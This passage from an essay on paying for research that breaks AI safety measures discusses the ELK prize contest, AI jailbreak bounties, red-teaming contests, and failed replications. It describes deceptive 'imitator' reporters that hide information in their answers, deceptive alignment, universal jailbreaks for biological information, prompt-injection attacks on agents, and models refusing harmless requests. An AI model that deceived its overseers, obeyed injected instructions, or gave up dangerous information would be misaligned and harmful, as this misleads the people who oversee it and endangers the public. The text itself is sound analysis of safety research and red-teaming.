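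Security researchers also complain that attacks get too much credit, and the attack-heavy conferences in Zhang's data give the complaint some support. Before the Heartbleed bug, for example, much of the internet relied on OpenSSL, yet it received only about $2,000 a year in donations. Large technology companies pledged several million dollars towards maintaining such software only after the bug got a name, a logo and worldwide press coverage.

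Microsoft tried to correct the balance in 2011 by offering a prize for defences instead of bugs. The following year it gave $200,000 to Vasilis Pappas, a doctoral student at Columbia University, for kBouncer, which was meant to stop attackers from combining fragments of a program's own code to make it misbehave. In 2014 Carlini and Wagner published a way to bypass kBouncer at USENIX Security.

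## Prizes for counterexamples: the builder-breaker contest on eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a research group that then consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, also ran a contest for builders, who submitted ideas on paper for training an AI system to report what it knows. But the judges usually had a counterexample to an idea before they awarded it a prize.

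### The vault and the two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner can see the room through a camera but can't operate the vault's many traps and sensors, so the AI operates them. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions. The AI then takes the actions whose forecast people would rate best.

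A forecast can show the diamond on its pedestal even if the actions would replace it with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera. But the predictor could hardly forecast the false picture without taking the tampering into account, so it must contain information that something is wrong. Christiano and colleagues want to add a second part, the reporter, which reads this information and answers plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a reporter that answers honestly.

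Training could produce an honest reporter, which translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. It could also produce an imitator, which gives the answer it predicts a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows | Honest reporter: "Is it there?" | Imitator: "Is it there?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
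| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and fakes the picture perfectly | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two cases with confidence, and in those cases the two reporters agree.

### A round of the game

Christiano and colleagues study the problem by playing a game in which a breaker answers each of the builder's training strategies with a counterexample.

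The builder starts with the obvious idea of training the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answers and hoping that it stays honest in complicated ones. The breaker replies with a specific world where the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of facts in which the probability of each fact depends on others, and people reason with a different network. The builder says the reporter should translate from the predictor's network to the human one. The breaker points out that the imitator would also get every training question right. If the people labelling the data ever made a mistake, the imitator would even score better than the honest reporter, because it would copy the mistake.

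The builder can now argue that the breaker's world is implausible or contradicts itself. For example, the builder might object that no real AI system reasons with a single tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues reject this objection because such a system is possible, and they require a strategy to work in every possible case, however unlikely. So the breaker wins, and the builder has to revise the strategy.

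The builder's next idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that an observer overlooks. The observer concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer makes the same mistake, so it scores worse in training than an honest one. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a better observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does well in training, but it still gives the wrong answer if the AI uses a trick that depends on physics people don't understand.

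The builder can then propose AI assistants that teach people such tricks. The breaker defeats this proposal by pointing out that teaching people everything the AI has learned might take far more computation than training the AI did. Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little computation.

The breaker's counterexample counts only if the AI understands the question, has the information to answer it correctly, and still gives an answer that is clearly wrong rather than debatable. The builder and the breaker can both leave details vague, as in an informal proof, provided they could fill them in if asked.

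These rules heavily favour the breaker. Christiano and colleagues chose them because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. Holden Karnofsky, who was on the Center's board, gives a more practical reason in *Consider trying the ELK contest* (2022). He worried that researchers in such a young field could easily spend years writing down insights that only seem important. They discover this sooner if a single counterexample is enough to reject an idea.

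### What the rules offered

The Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposal. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal earned at least $5,000, even if it didn't solve the problem, if it handled every counterexample already on the Center's list, so that a breaker would need a new one. The $50,000 was for a proposal that the Center had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break.

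The rules offered money for counterexamples only as part of a proposal. One way for a proposal to qualify for an intermediate prize was to "come with novel counterexamples". An entrant could describe a broad idea and then show why every version of it must fail.

This changes the incentive to test one's own work. In the model of the builder's choice, a builder who finds a flaw in their own method gives up V, the value of publishing the method as sound, for a smaller reward, N. In this contest, a builder who had already qualified for a prize could expect $5,000 for staying quiet about a new flaw and possibly more for describing it, so N could exceed V.

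The rules list no prize for breaking somebody else's proposal. Publishing a counterexample could even hurt the person who found it, because once it appeared in the comments below the rules, every later entry had to address it. Anyone who planned to enter had a reason to save a good counterexample for their own submission. A reader had earlier suggested a tournament for builders and breakers, and the Center replied that it was planning a narrower contest for proposals.

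The Center also limited which counterexamples counted. It advised entrants not to worry about a predictor that had learned a more complicated kind of optimisation than drawing inferences. It told one reader that it would definitely pay the full $50,000 for a proposal it could break only with such a predictor.

### What the judges paid for

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 in prizes for eight people, chosen from 30 proposals that 25 people submitted. The list names only seven people and includes Jacob Hilton twice. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned another $15,000, but his seat on the board made him ineligible.

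By the end of the contest the Center had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, as it reported in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. The average main prize was therefore

($274,000 − $24,000) / 32 ≈ $7,800

and nobody won $50,000.

Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours, so his $15,000 would have come to at least $500 an hour. But the average payment across all 197 proposals was about $1,400, and nearly three-quarters of them earned nothing. If each proposal took as long as his, entrants earned roughly $45 to $70 an hour on average.

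Whether a proposal got $1,000 or at least $5,000 depended largely on what the Center had to assume to break it. The most popular winning strategy was to make the reporter's answers useful to a second AI performing some task. Builders hoped that true answers would be the most useful. The Center's first counterexample was a reporter that gives false answers but hides useful information in their wording. The judges thought that a reporter could almost always do this, so a proposal that failed this way got only a $1,000 honourable mention.

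Some entrants prevented this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. The Center could break these versions only by supposing that the reporter could hide its message in claims nobody can check, such as claims about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The judges considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded full prizes.

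The largest prize in the first round, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, who proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. For example, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The true situation has barely changed since the ninth attempt, so an honest reporter's answers barely change either, but the imitator's answer suddenly switches from the diamond being gone to the diamond being safe.

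The Center's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence's text but reverses its meaning, so a tiny change inside the predictor could also abruptly change an honest reporter's answers. Marks still kept his $20,000. As in NIST's competition, a builder could lose without disgrace, but this contest could also pay a builder who lost.

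The Center had nothing like NIST's numerical levels of strength, so its judges had to decide for themselves which assumptions were substantial. They admitted that they had made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which they didn't plan to correct because they lacked the time. They also warned that a proposal's failure to win a prize didn't consistently reflect its value. That warning would have helped entrants more than future employers, who would probably see only the list of winners.

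### Disputes over counterexamples

Builders who disagree with a counterexample to an ELK proposal have to argue against it, because nobody can run the counterexample to settle the dispute, as a cryptographer can run an attack.

Several entrants proposed detecting the imitator by its resemblance to a program that predicts human behaviour. The Center replied that training might produce an imitator so thoroughly scrambled that no other program could use its inner workings. One reader objected that known ways of scrambling a program this well are extremely slow. With one published method, an ordinary processor would need about 10^27 years to scramble a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers.

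The answer was that scrambling multiplies the resources required by a fixed factor, while the breaker may assume that honest translation takes more resources than imitation by any factor at all. The reader conceded that this was enough under the contest's rules but still expected the scrambling to fail in practice. Both positions are reasonable. The counterexample shows that the proposal isn't guaranteed to work, but it is little evidence of whether the proposal would work on a system somebody might build.

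In another exchange, an entrant insisted that the Center's counterexample didn't apply to one of their proposals. After several long replies, the person answering for the Center realised they had been discussing a different submission by the same entrant. The Center's respondent then sketched a new counterexample, noting that it was not yet a formal description. This entrant had to persuade the breaker, whereas Fort could find the error in the attack on his defence by reading its code.

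### Who did the breaking

The Alignment Research Center's researchers did most of the breaking as part of their job. The results list the winning builders under each strategy but don't credit the counterexamples to anyone. The Center said several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. Some of those entrants may have received larger prizes as a result, but the Center gave no separate figure for counterexamples.

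A case from before the contest also suggests that builders had the better chance of being paid. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* gives counterexamples to several ideas that outsiders had suggested. One was to train the AI to predict what an imaginary extra sensor would show. The Center noted that someone it calls Rohin had privately suggested both this idea and the counterexample.

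When the contest opened, the Center gave four people retroactive prizes for existing proposals: David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000). Rohin was not among them, but this is weak evidence because he may have declined a prize or been ineligible.

The Center had good reasons to pay mainly for building. It could already describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of, so it needed new strategies more than counterexamples. It also needed staff. According to Karnofsky, the contest was mostly meant to find people the Center might hire, and the Center worried that suitable candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated the experience they needed. A student or independent researcher who won a prize could get a job as well as money. But someone good at finding counterexamples could show this only by submitting a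 proposal.

No one was about to use these proposals to protect a real system. Builders did not claim that their ideas were safe, and the judges looked for flaws in the entries before awarding prizes, so outside breakers were less necessary than for published defences.

### A quarter of a prize

Dalrymple, one of the retroactive winners, suggested that the Center give 25% of his $5,000 prize ($1,250) to Scott Viteri, and he believed that it had done so. In a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he explained that he had read an earlier comment by Viteri and would have been about half as likely to have his idea without it.

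Dalrymple based the figure on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward. It gives each contributor the average of what they add, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If Viteri comes first, his comment alone wins nothing. If he comes second, he raises the expected prize from P/2 to P. His share is

½ · 0 + ½ · (P − P/2) = P/4

and Dalrymple gets the other three-quarters. If Dalrymple could never have had the idea without the comment, the rule would have given them half each.

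Under the priority rule, by contrast, someone whose remark prompted a finding gets an acknowledgement at best. Splitting credit by Shapley value could also reward breakers. If a counterexample doubled a builder's chance of finding a better method, the breaker would get a quarter of the credit for that method. But only the builder can estimate how much someone else's contribution helped, and most builders would gain by estimating low. Dalrymple volunteered an estimate that cost him money. Viteri later won $10,000 in the first round for a proposal of his own.

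### After the contest

Most submissions explored approaches the Center had already considered, so the contest brought it fewer new ideas than the number of entries might suggest. The Center said it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. But the rules promised money for understanding the problem as well as for originality, so an entrant who rediscovered a known idea could still win a prize.

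The Center also published an organised account of which ideas failed and why, which conferences rarely do. It grouped about 90% of the submissions into families and gave counterexamples to each family. Most of the unsuccessful entrants got no money, but their work was preserved, whereas the work in an abandoned research project is usually lost.

After the contest, Xu put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three. He said about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed any fundamental obstacle. One reader thought insisting on the worst case was a mistake because it excluded the most promising approaches. The Alignment Research Center then released a paper on how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent, a mathematical question it described as central to its approach to ELK.

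The AI Alignment Prize, an earlier contest that ran from 2017 to 2019, showed how hard it is to keep such prizes going. It attracted 40 and 37 entries in its first two rounds but only 12 and 10 in its last two. The difficulties noted at the time were a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time. The ELK contest drew far more entries, probably because it offered larger prizes and the prospect of a job, but its organisers were also short of time for judging.

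### Paying for criticism of a position

Some prizes reward people for challenging an opinion without requiring them to propose a method. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, awarded a first prize of $50,000 in its AI Worldviews Contest to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that prices in financial markets do not reflect an expectation of human-level AI in the next 30 years. Quintin Pope won another $50,000 for disputing that evolution provides evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities that its safety training fails to keep up with.

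David Wheaton received a second prize of $37,500 for an essay arguing that deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely to arise by default. A deceptively aligned AI system behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Zach Freitas-Groff won the same amount for using comparable past events to estimate the risk of an AI takeover.

The largest prize in the ELK contest was $20,000. Each of these four essays won more than that, although Halperin, Mazlish and Chow shared their prize. The critics also didn't have to offer a solution. Conferences might well have turned their essays down.

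Such essays are harder to judge than ELK counterexamples. A counterexample either describes a consistent case or it doesn't, even if people sometimes argue about which. No comparable test exists for a claim that something is less than 1% likely, so a judge has to decide how persuasive the essay is. Open Philanthropy was also paying for challenges to its own views. It had good reason to want strong criticism, since it was spending money based on those views, but any sponsor in that position may find some criticisms easier to accept than others.

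Open Philanthropy gave a further $75,000, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on forecasting risks to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Like the Center's retroactive prizes, this award went to existing work, so the sponsor could judge the work before paying, but nobody deciding whether to start such work could have counted on the money.

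## Bounties and competitions that pay for breaking AI safeguards

Open Philanthropy rewarded the forecasters after they finished, whereas a bounty's sponsor sets the reward in advance. AI companies now offer bounties for breaking safeguards on products already in use. The largest rewards are for jailbreaks that get dangerous biological information out of a language model. Companies either let selected researchers test in private or help fund competitions that anyone can enter.

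### The terms of a private bounty

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives the terms as of March 2026. The target is a set of classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous content. Researchers apply through an online form. Those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement and join through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other firms. They receive a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers, and can submit reports at any time.

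Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of questions. The company uses an internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and it alone decides whether they reveal enough to earn a reward.

The company that built the safeguard decides whether it has failed and how much to pay for the failure. In Microsoft's SIKE challenge, by contrast, anyone could check a solution against a published fingerprint, so Microsoft had little to decide. Anthropic has a reason to judge fairly, because researchers would stop applying if they felt cheated. But participants are not allowed to reveal who else is taking part, which makes it hard for them to compare how Anthropic treated them.

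Anthropic at first offered up to $15,000 for breaking a system it had not yet released. It later raised the maximum to $25,000 for breaking an updated version that protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

OpenAI's private bounties also concern biology. In July 2025 it promised $25,000 to the first person or team to get answers to all ten of its test questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. It offered the same prizes for GPT-5 the following month. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* cut the questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize.

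These prizes applied the priority rule to cash awards. Someone who found a second universal jailbreak a day after the first could receive only a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion, even if the method was completely different. Anthropic's terms are better for later finders because it pays for each new jailbreak.

In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It did not say whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. If capable people had tried for months without winning, that would be some evidence that the safeguard was strong, whereas the size of the reward alone shows only what OpenAI is willing to pay.

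OpenAI pays more for ordinary software flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that an exceptional flaw can earn up to $100,000 before bonuses. Good reports earn a higher payment, and researchers who keep finding flaws can move up through five loyalty tiers with growing bonuses, which rewards a career of looking for flaws better than a single large prize does.

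### Competitions that anyone can enter

Gray Swan, a security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, runs most of the large public contests. Its biggest contest of 2025 lasted from 8 March to 6 April. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, was the main sponsor, with additional funding from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked AI agents (models that can use tools such as databases and email) without knowing which company had made each one.

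An automated judge immediately told participants whether an attack counted. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that experts from UK AISI and its American counterpart calibrated the judge, and that participants could appeal its decisions to a human reviewer. This protects participants better than a private bounty does, because the people reviewing the appeals had not built the model.

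The contest divided its $171,800 as follows:

| What Gray Swan paid for | Prize money |
| --- | --- |
| Places on the leaderboards for breaking the most targets | $86,000 |
| A share of a pool for every successful break | $45,000 |
| Being first to break a model on every target in a weekly round | $25,800 |
| Finding harmless requests that a model wrongly refused | $10,000 |
| A first successful break by a newcomer | $5,000 |

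The $10,000 for wrong refusals corrects a weakness in most bounties, which pay only for jailbreaks. A builder can make a model very hard to break by having it refuse almost everything, and bounty hunters then have no financial reason to report that the model has become useless.

Microsoft ran a more academic competition from December 2024 to February 2025, inviting researchers to develop attacks against specific defences for an AI email assistant. Participants were therefore doing adaptive evaluation. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the challenge was one of four official competitions at a conference on secure machine learning, so the winners had a conference result to put on their CVs.

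Even a contest with a large prize can leave it unclear which findings qualify. OpenAI's 2025 challenge offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unidentified vulnerabilities in two models that anyone could download. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, objects that it was unclear which vulnerabilities were already known and whether OpenAI had dealt with them. A researcher could spend weeks on a flaw and then learn that it was not new.

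### What a participant can expect to earn

Four events have enough published figures to work out an average. Gray Swan reports the results of its first contest, held in autumn 2024. Gray Swan (2025) reports the results of the contest with UK AISI, and The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives the number of participants. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* covers an open challenge on Anthropic's classifiers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later three-week contest on Gray Swan's platform.

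| Event | Participants | Attempts | Prize money | Average per participant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Gray Swan contest | 631 | 100,000 | $40,000 | $63 |
| Anthropic's open challenge | 339 | over 300,000 chats | $55,000 | $162 |
| Gray Swan with UK AISI | nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million | $171,800 | about $86 |
| Contest in Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | about 272,000 | $40,000 | $86 |

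Most participants got much less than the average. Four teams shared all the money in Anthropic's open challenge. In the contest with UK AISI, 161 people won money, fewer than one in ten participants. The top ten people on the leaderboard received a total of $53,712, or 31% of the money. The other 151 winners averaged about $780, and up to 50 of them may have received only the $100 for newcomers.

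Leaderboard rank was a poor predictor of earnings. The top five people each broke 924 targets, probably the maximum available, and were ranked by speed. The person in fourth place earned the most, $9,262, while the winner earned $7,332. Both earned most of their money from other prizes, since first place on the overall leaderboard paid only $2,000.

Gray Swan paid out only when someone's prizes totaled at least $100 and carried smaller amounts over to future competitions, so people did not always receive small winnings. Its shared pools could also pay very little per break, such as $1 each if 15,000 breaks split a $15,000 pool.

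Hourly pay is harder to calculate because organisers rarely record time. Gray Swan banned automated tools in the contest with UK AISI, so people had to write their attacks by hand. If each of the 1.8 million attempts took just one minute, participants spent 30,000 hours and earned an average of

$171,800 / 30,000 ≈ $5.70 an hour

and they earned less if an attempt took longer.

Anthropic did estimate the time people spent on its first classifier test, the two-month exercise with ten forbidden questions. Anthropic says that 183 active participants worked for over 3,000 hours, which is about 16 hours each. None of them found a universal jailbreak. If each participant had the same probability p of finding one, the probability that all 183 would fail is (1 − p)^183. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1.6%, so the true chance was probably no higher than that. At a reward of $15,000, the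 most a participant could reasonably have expected was

0.016 × $15,000 / 16.4 hours ≈ $15 an hour

leaving out any partial awards. A specialist's chances are better than a beginner's, and so some people may have been right to try. But someone choosing between this and paid work would need to be either unusually skilled or interested in more than the money.

Many participants seem to have motives besides money. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company. He earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year, less than $10 each. He started because he found it funny to watch models fail, and later came to think the testing was important.

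Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026, according to its *Latest News*. More money will not necessarily raise average pay, because it also attracts more people. If all of the platform's roughly 15,000 users took part, the average would be $20.

### Who benefits from the failed attempts

These contests pay only for successes, but the sponsor also learns from the failures. About 97% of attempts failed in both the UK AISI contest and the one that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The organisers need to count those failures to compare how well different models resist attack. In the second contest, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and a company whose model is at the lower end can advertise the fact. The 3,000 hours of unsuccessful attacks on Anthropic's prototype gave the company evidence that the system was hard to break.

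Organisers also keep the attacks and share them. Gray Swan gave the full set from the UK AISI contest to the sponsoring laboratories, which could use it to test their next models. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company in the project the attacks on its own models and on freely downloadable ones, and gave the full set to UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, the US standards institute that CAISI belongs to, also published findings from the contest.

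Gray Swan sells security products, so it benefits too. In its 2025 rules, it told participants that it did not train its defences on their attacks. Forbes BiH later reported that the company uses contest data to train both Shade, a program that attacks AI systems automatically, and Cygnal, which blocks harmful requests and answers. The terms may have changed in between. According to the same article, Gray Swan has raised $40 million at a $200 million valuation. By June 2025, it had paid participants a little over $370,000.

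It is much harder to find out what sponsors repaired, because AI companies, unlike OpenSSL's developers after Heartbleed, rarely link a repair to a particular report. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on two of Google's models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model was clearly more robust, but the paper does not show that the contest was the reason.

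Most visibly, Anthropic and OpenAI have turned occasional tests into permanent bounty programmes and raised the rewards. Anthropic also lists its bounty among the protections for its more capable models, alongside classifiers and contractors who watch online forums for new jailbreaks. When a company cites a bounty as a protection, outsiders have more reason to care whether good researchers take part and what they find.

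### Whether the money leads to career credit

Public contests can help someone get a job. Gray Swan and UK AISI offered fast-tracked interviews to the top ten participants in their 2025 contest. Gray Swan (2025) says it had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from its participants by June 2025. It also promotes public profiles with verified results. In an announcement of its weekly training challenges, it claims to have connected dozens of people to contracts and jobs.

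These figures come from Gray Swan, a recruiter with an obvious interest in making its contests look like a good route into the profession. Even so, the contests offer more than a conference does to someone with no academic background. Gray Swan says some of its best participants were writers, lawyers and students with no formal training. They would struggle to show the same skill by publishing papers.

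A leaderboard is a limited credential, though. Most of the top ten in 2025 used pseudonyms, so an employer has to take an applicant's word that a ranking is theirs or ask Gray Swan. An employer also can't tell much from a score about whether someone had an original idea or applied one idea to many targets. In that contest, each new combination of model and target counted as another break, so a participant could rank high with a single method that worked everywhere, which is close to the repetitive work that Rando complained about in jailbreak papers.

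Contests rarely lead to authorship for participants. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues lists authors from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and CAISI. One of its main findings was that a few attacks worked on many models and tasks with only small changes. The researchers identified five groups of such attacks, and four participants had each supplied all the attacks in one group. The most successful group worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and nine models. In an ordinary research project, someone who made such a discovery could expect to be an author, but the paper describes these four only as "individual users".

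People whose attacks produce a headline result seem to deserve more than a share of a $40,000 prize pool. There is a case for not naming the four participants, since the organisers designed the tasks, ran the contest and analysed about 272,000 attempts, and the participants may not have known how far their attacks would spread. But organisers could at least ask such people whether they want to be named.

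Private bounties pay more but allow participants much less public credit. Participants in Anthropic's programme may disclose that it exists and that Anthropic selected them. They need permission to disclose anything else about it, including jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. The permitted disclosures don't include rewards, so without permission, someone who earned $35,000 could put no more on a CV than someone who found nothing. OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 confidentiality terms covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

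Anthropic may also indefinitely store, share or publish whatever participants submit, without owing them anything further. It could therefore write a paper about a jailbreak that the person who discovered it is forbidden to describe.

Whether a private bounty programme is worth joining depends on the researcher. An independent tester may be glad to earn $35,000 without writing a paper. A doctoral student might do better to study a freely downloadable model and publish the results, even without a bounty. Joining a private programme could make it harder to publish later, because the student may learn details of the classifiers that they have agreed not to reveal. A laboratory employee would probably need their employer's consent to test a competitor's product.

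Gray Swan's 2025 rules were closer to the fixed deadlines for disclosing software flaws, since participants had to keep their attacks private only until 30 days after the contest. That delay gives a sponsor some time to respond and still lets the finder publish afterward. But seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous at the request of the companies that made them, so participants who broke one of those still could not say which company had made it.

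### Why sponsors want secrecy and narrow rules

Sponsors have good reasons to keep working jailbreaks secret. A universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about biological weapons could help someone cause enormous harm. The company may not be able to fix the weakness as quickly as it could correct a line of faulty code, because it may have to retrain a classifier and then check that the new version doesn't block too many harmless questions.

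Keeping an attack secret can still be useful after a company has fixed its own model, because an attack on one model often works on others. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had broken the most robust model in their contest and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% of them worked, depending on the model. If the first company fixed its product and then let the finder publish the attack, publication could expose its competitors' users.

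Dziemian and colleagues dealt with this by publishing 95 attacks that worked on a freely available model but on none of the commercial ones. They also released the software for running the tests, so other researchers could check part of the work without receiving the most dangerous material. A bounty sponsor could do the same and credit the finders by name.

Sponsors also keep much secret that would be harmless to publish, such as how many people tested OpenAI's safeguards, for how long, and how many prizes the company paid. HackerOne published such figures for Anthropic's open challenge and reported that one team had found a universal jailbreak. Companies may fear that such numbers would make their products look unsafe, but that concern is about reputation rather than biological risk.

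Narrow rules are easier to defend because hunters and judges can work from a fixed set of questions, whereas a sponsor that paid for every undesirable answer would spend most of its money on trivial cases. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which is separate from its private biology programme, covers flaws that could cause harm even if they do not count as security vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the public programme excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find.

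SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI may also reward flaws outside the listed categories if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. Requiring a specific fix is reasonable for a company that wants to improve its product, but some of the most important failures may not have one. A researcher who showed that a whole type of safeguard could never work might have trouble collecting a bounty, even though that finding would be more valuable than another jailbreak.

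Weedon raises a related concern about who chooses the targets. In its 2025 challenge, OpenAI called for new vulnerabilities and put little emphasis on familiar problems, such as misinformation and unhealthy attachments to chatbots. If researchers depend on a sponsor's money, they will spend less time on harms that the sponsor leaves out.

### Legal protection outside the programmes

Someone who tests a commercial model without joining a programme may break its terms of service, since companies commonly forbid attempts to get around their safeguards. The company could close the person's account or, in principle, sue. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that fear of these penalties was discouraging useful research. They asked companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good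 faith.

A promise not to sue is little help to a student whose account the company closes halfway through a study, because the student can no longer finish the experiments. Companies are also more likely to close accounts than to sue, because it costs them much less. Without a promise not to sue or close accounts, researchers have a reason to study whichever company seems most tolerant, so the least tolerant company gets the least scrutiny.

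Companies can reply that someone trying to build a weapon could also claim to be a researcher. This is a serious problem, because an honest test and a malicious attack may look the same at first. Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect only people who follow rules for responsible research and disclosure, and suggested that trusted outside institutions could help vet them. Outside vetting would be slower than letting anyone test, but the company would no longer choose all of its own critics.

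They considered existing access programmes an inadequate substitute because companies select the participants and the programmes reach too few people. The private bounties have the same weakness. Anthropic gives accepted participants a special version of its model for authorised red-teaming, which should make them somewhat less worried about being banned, but rejected applicants get no such permission.

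In 2025, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which covers what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard form for reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a way to pass each report to every organisation the flaw might affect. The results from Dziemian and colleagues make the last proposal look more urgent. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company under a strict non-disclosure agreement may be unable to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

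OpenAI has gone some way towards the broader programmes that they recommended. It says the same teams handle reports to its safety and security bounties and can move reports between them, so a researcher does not lose out by choosing the wrong form. Anthropic says it wants its bounty to provide a central, legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, but researchers must still apply and sign the non-disclosure agreement before they can claim a reward. A student who finds a serious flaw by accident and wants to write about it would have to decide whether the reward was worth giving up the paper.

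## Failed replications of AI safety results

Someone who suspects that a published AI safety finding is wrong has to rebuild the experiment before learning whether there is anything to report. Usually nobody sponsors this work, whereas a bounty hunter who attacks a product gets paid if the attack works.

Replicating a result takes the original code or enough detail to rewrite it, the same model, which its maker may no longer offer, and enough computing time. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check what researchers had released with 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025. A third of the papers came with code, data and the trained model. Another 44% lacked the trained model, so a replicator would have to train one, and 13% had no code. Of 100 papers chosen for closer study, only 20 stated how much computing time the experiment needed.

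The replicator also has to decide what the paper claimed. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams distinguish repeating an experiment in its original set-up from testing whether the finding holds when the method or data change. A finding that replicates in the original set-up can easily fail under those changes.

When a replication fails, either the claim is false or the replicator made a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 published claims are true, and that a careful replicator reproduces 90% of the true ones and none of the false ones. The replicator will fail 28 times, and in 20 of those cases (71%) the claim is false. An inexperienced replicator who reproduces only half of the true claims will fail 60 times, and the claim will be false in only a third of those cases. This is why a failure by an inexperienced replicator persuades few people.

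Schaeffer and colleagues write from experience that junior researchers who can't reproduce work from a famous laboratory may face unfair criticism and come to doubt themselves. Students in that position often assume the mistake is theirs and move on without telling anyone.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposed a way to find the knowledge stored in a language model without trusting its answers or relying on human labels. The problem is close to the one in the ELK contest, but people could test this proposal on real models.

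Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two copies, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads each copy. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and gives each copy a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", training tries to minimise

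(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that gives both answers 50%. Burns and colleagues expected that a model's knowledge would satisfy both conditions and that few other things inside the model would.

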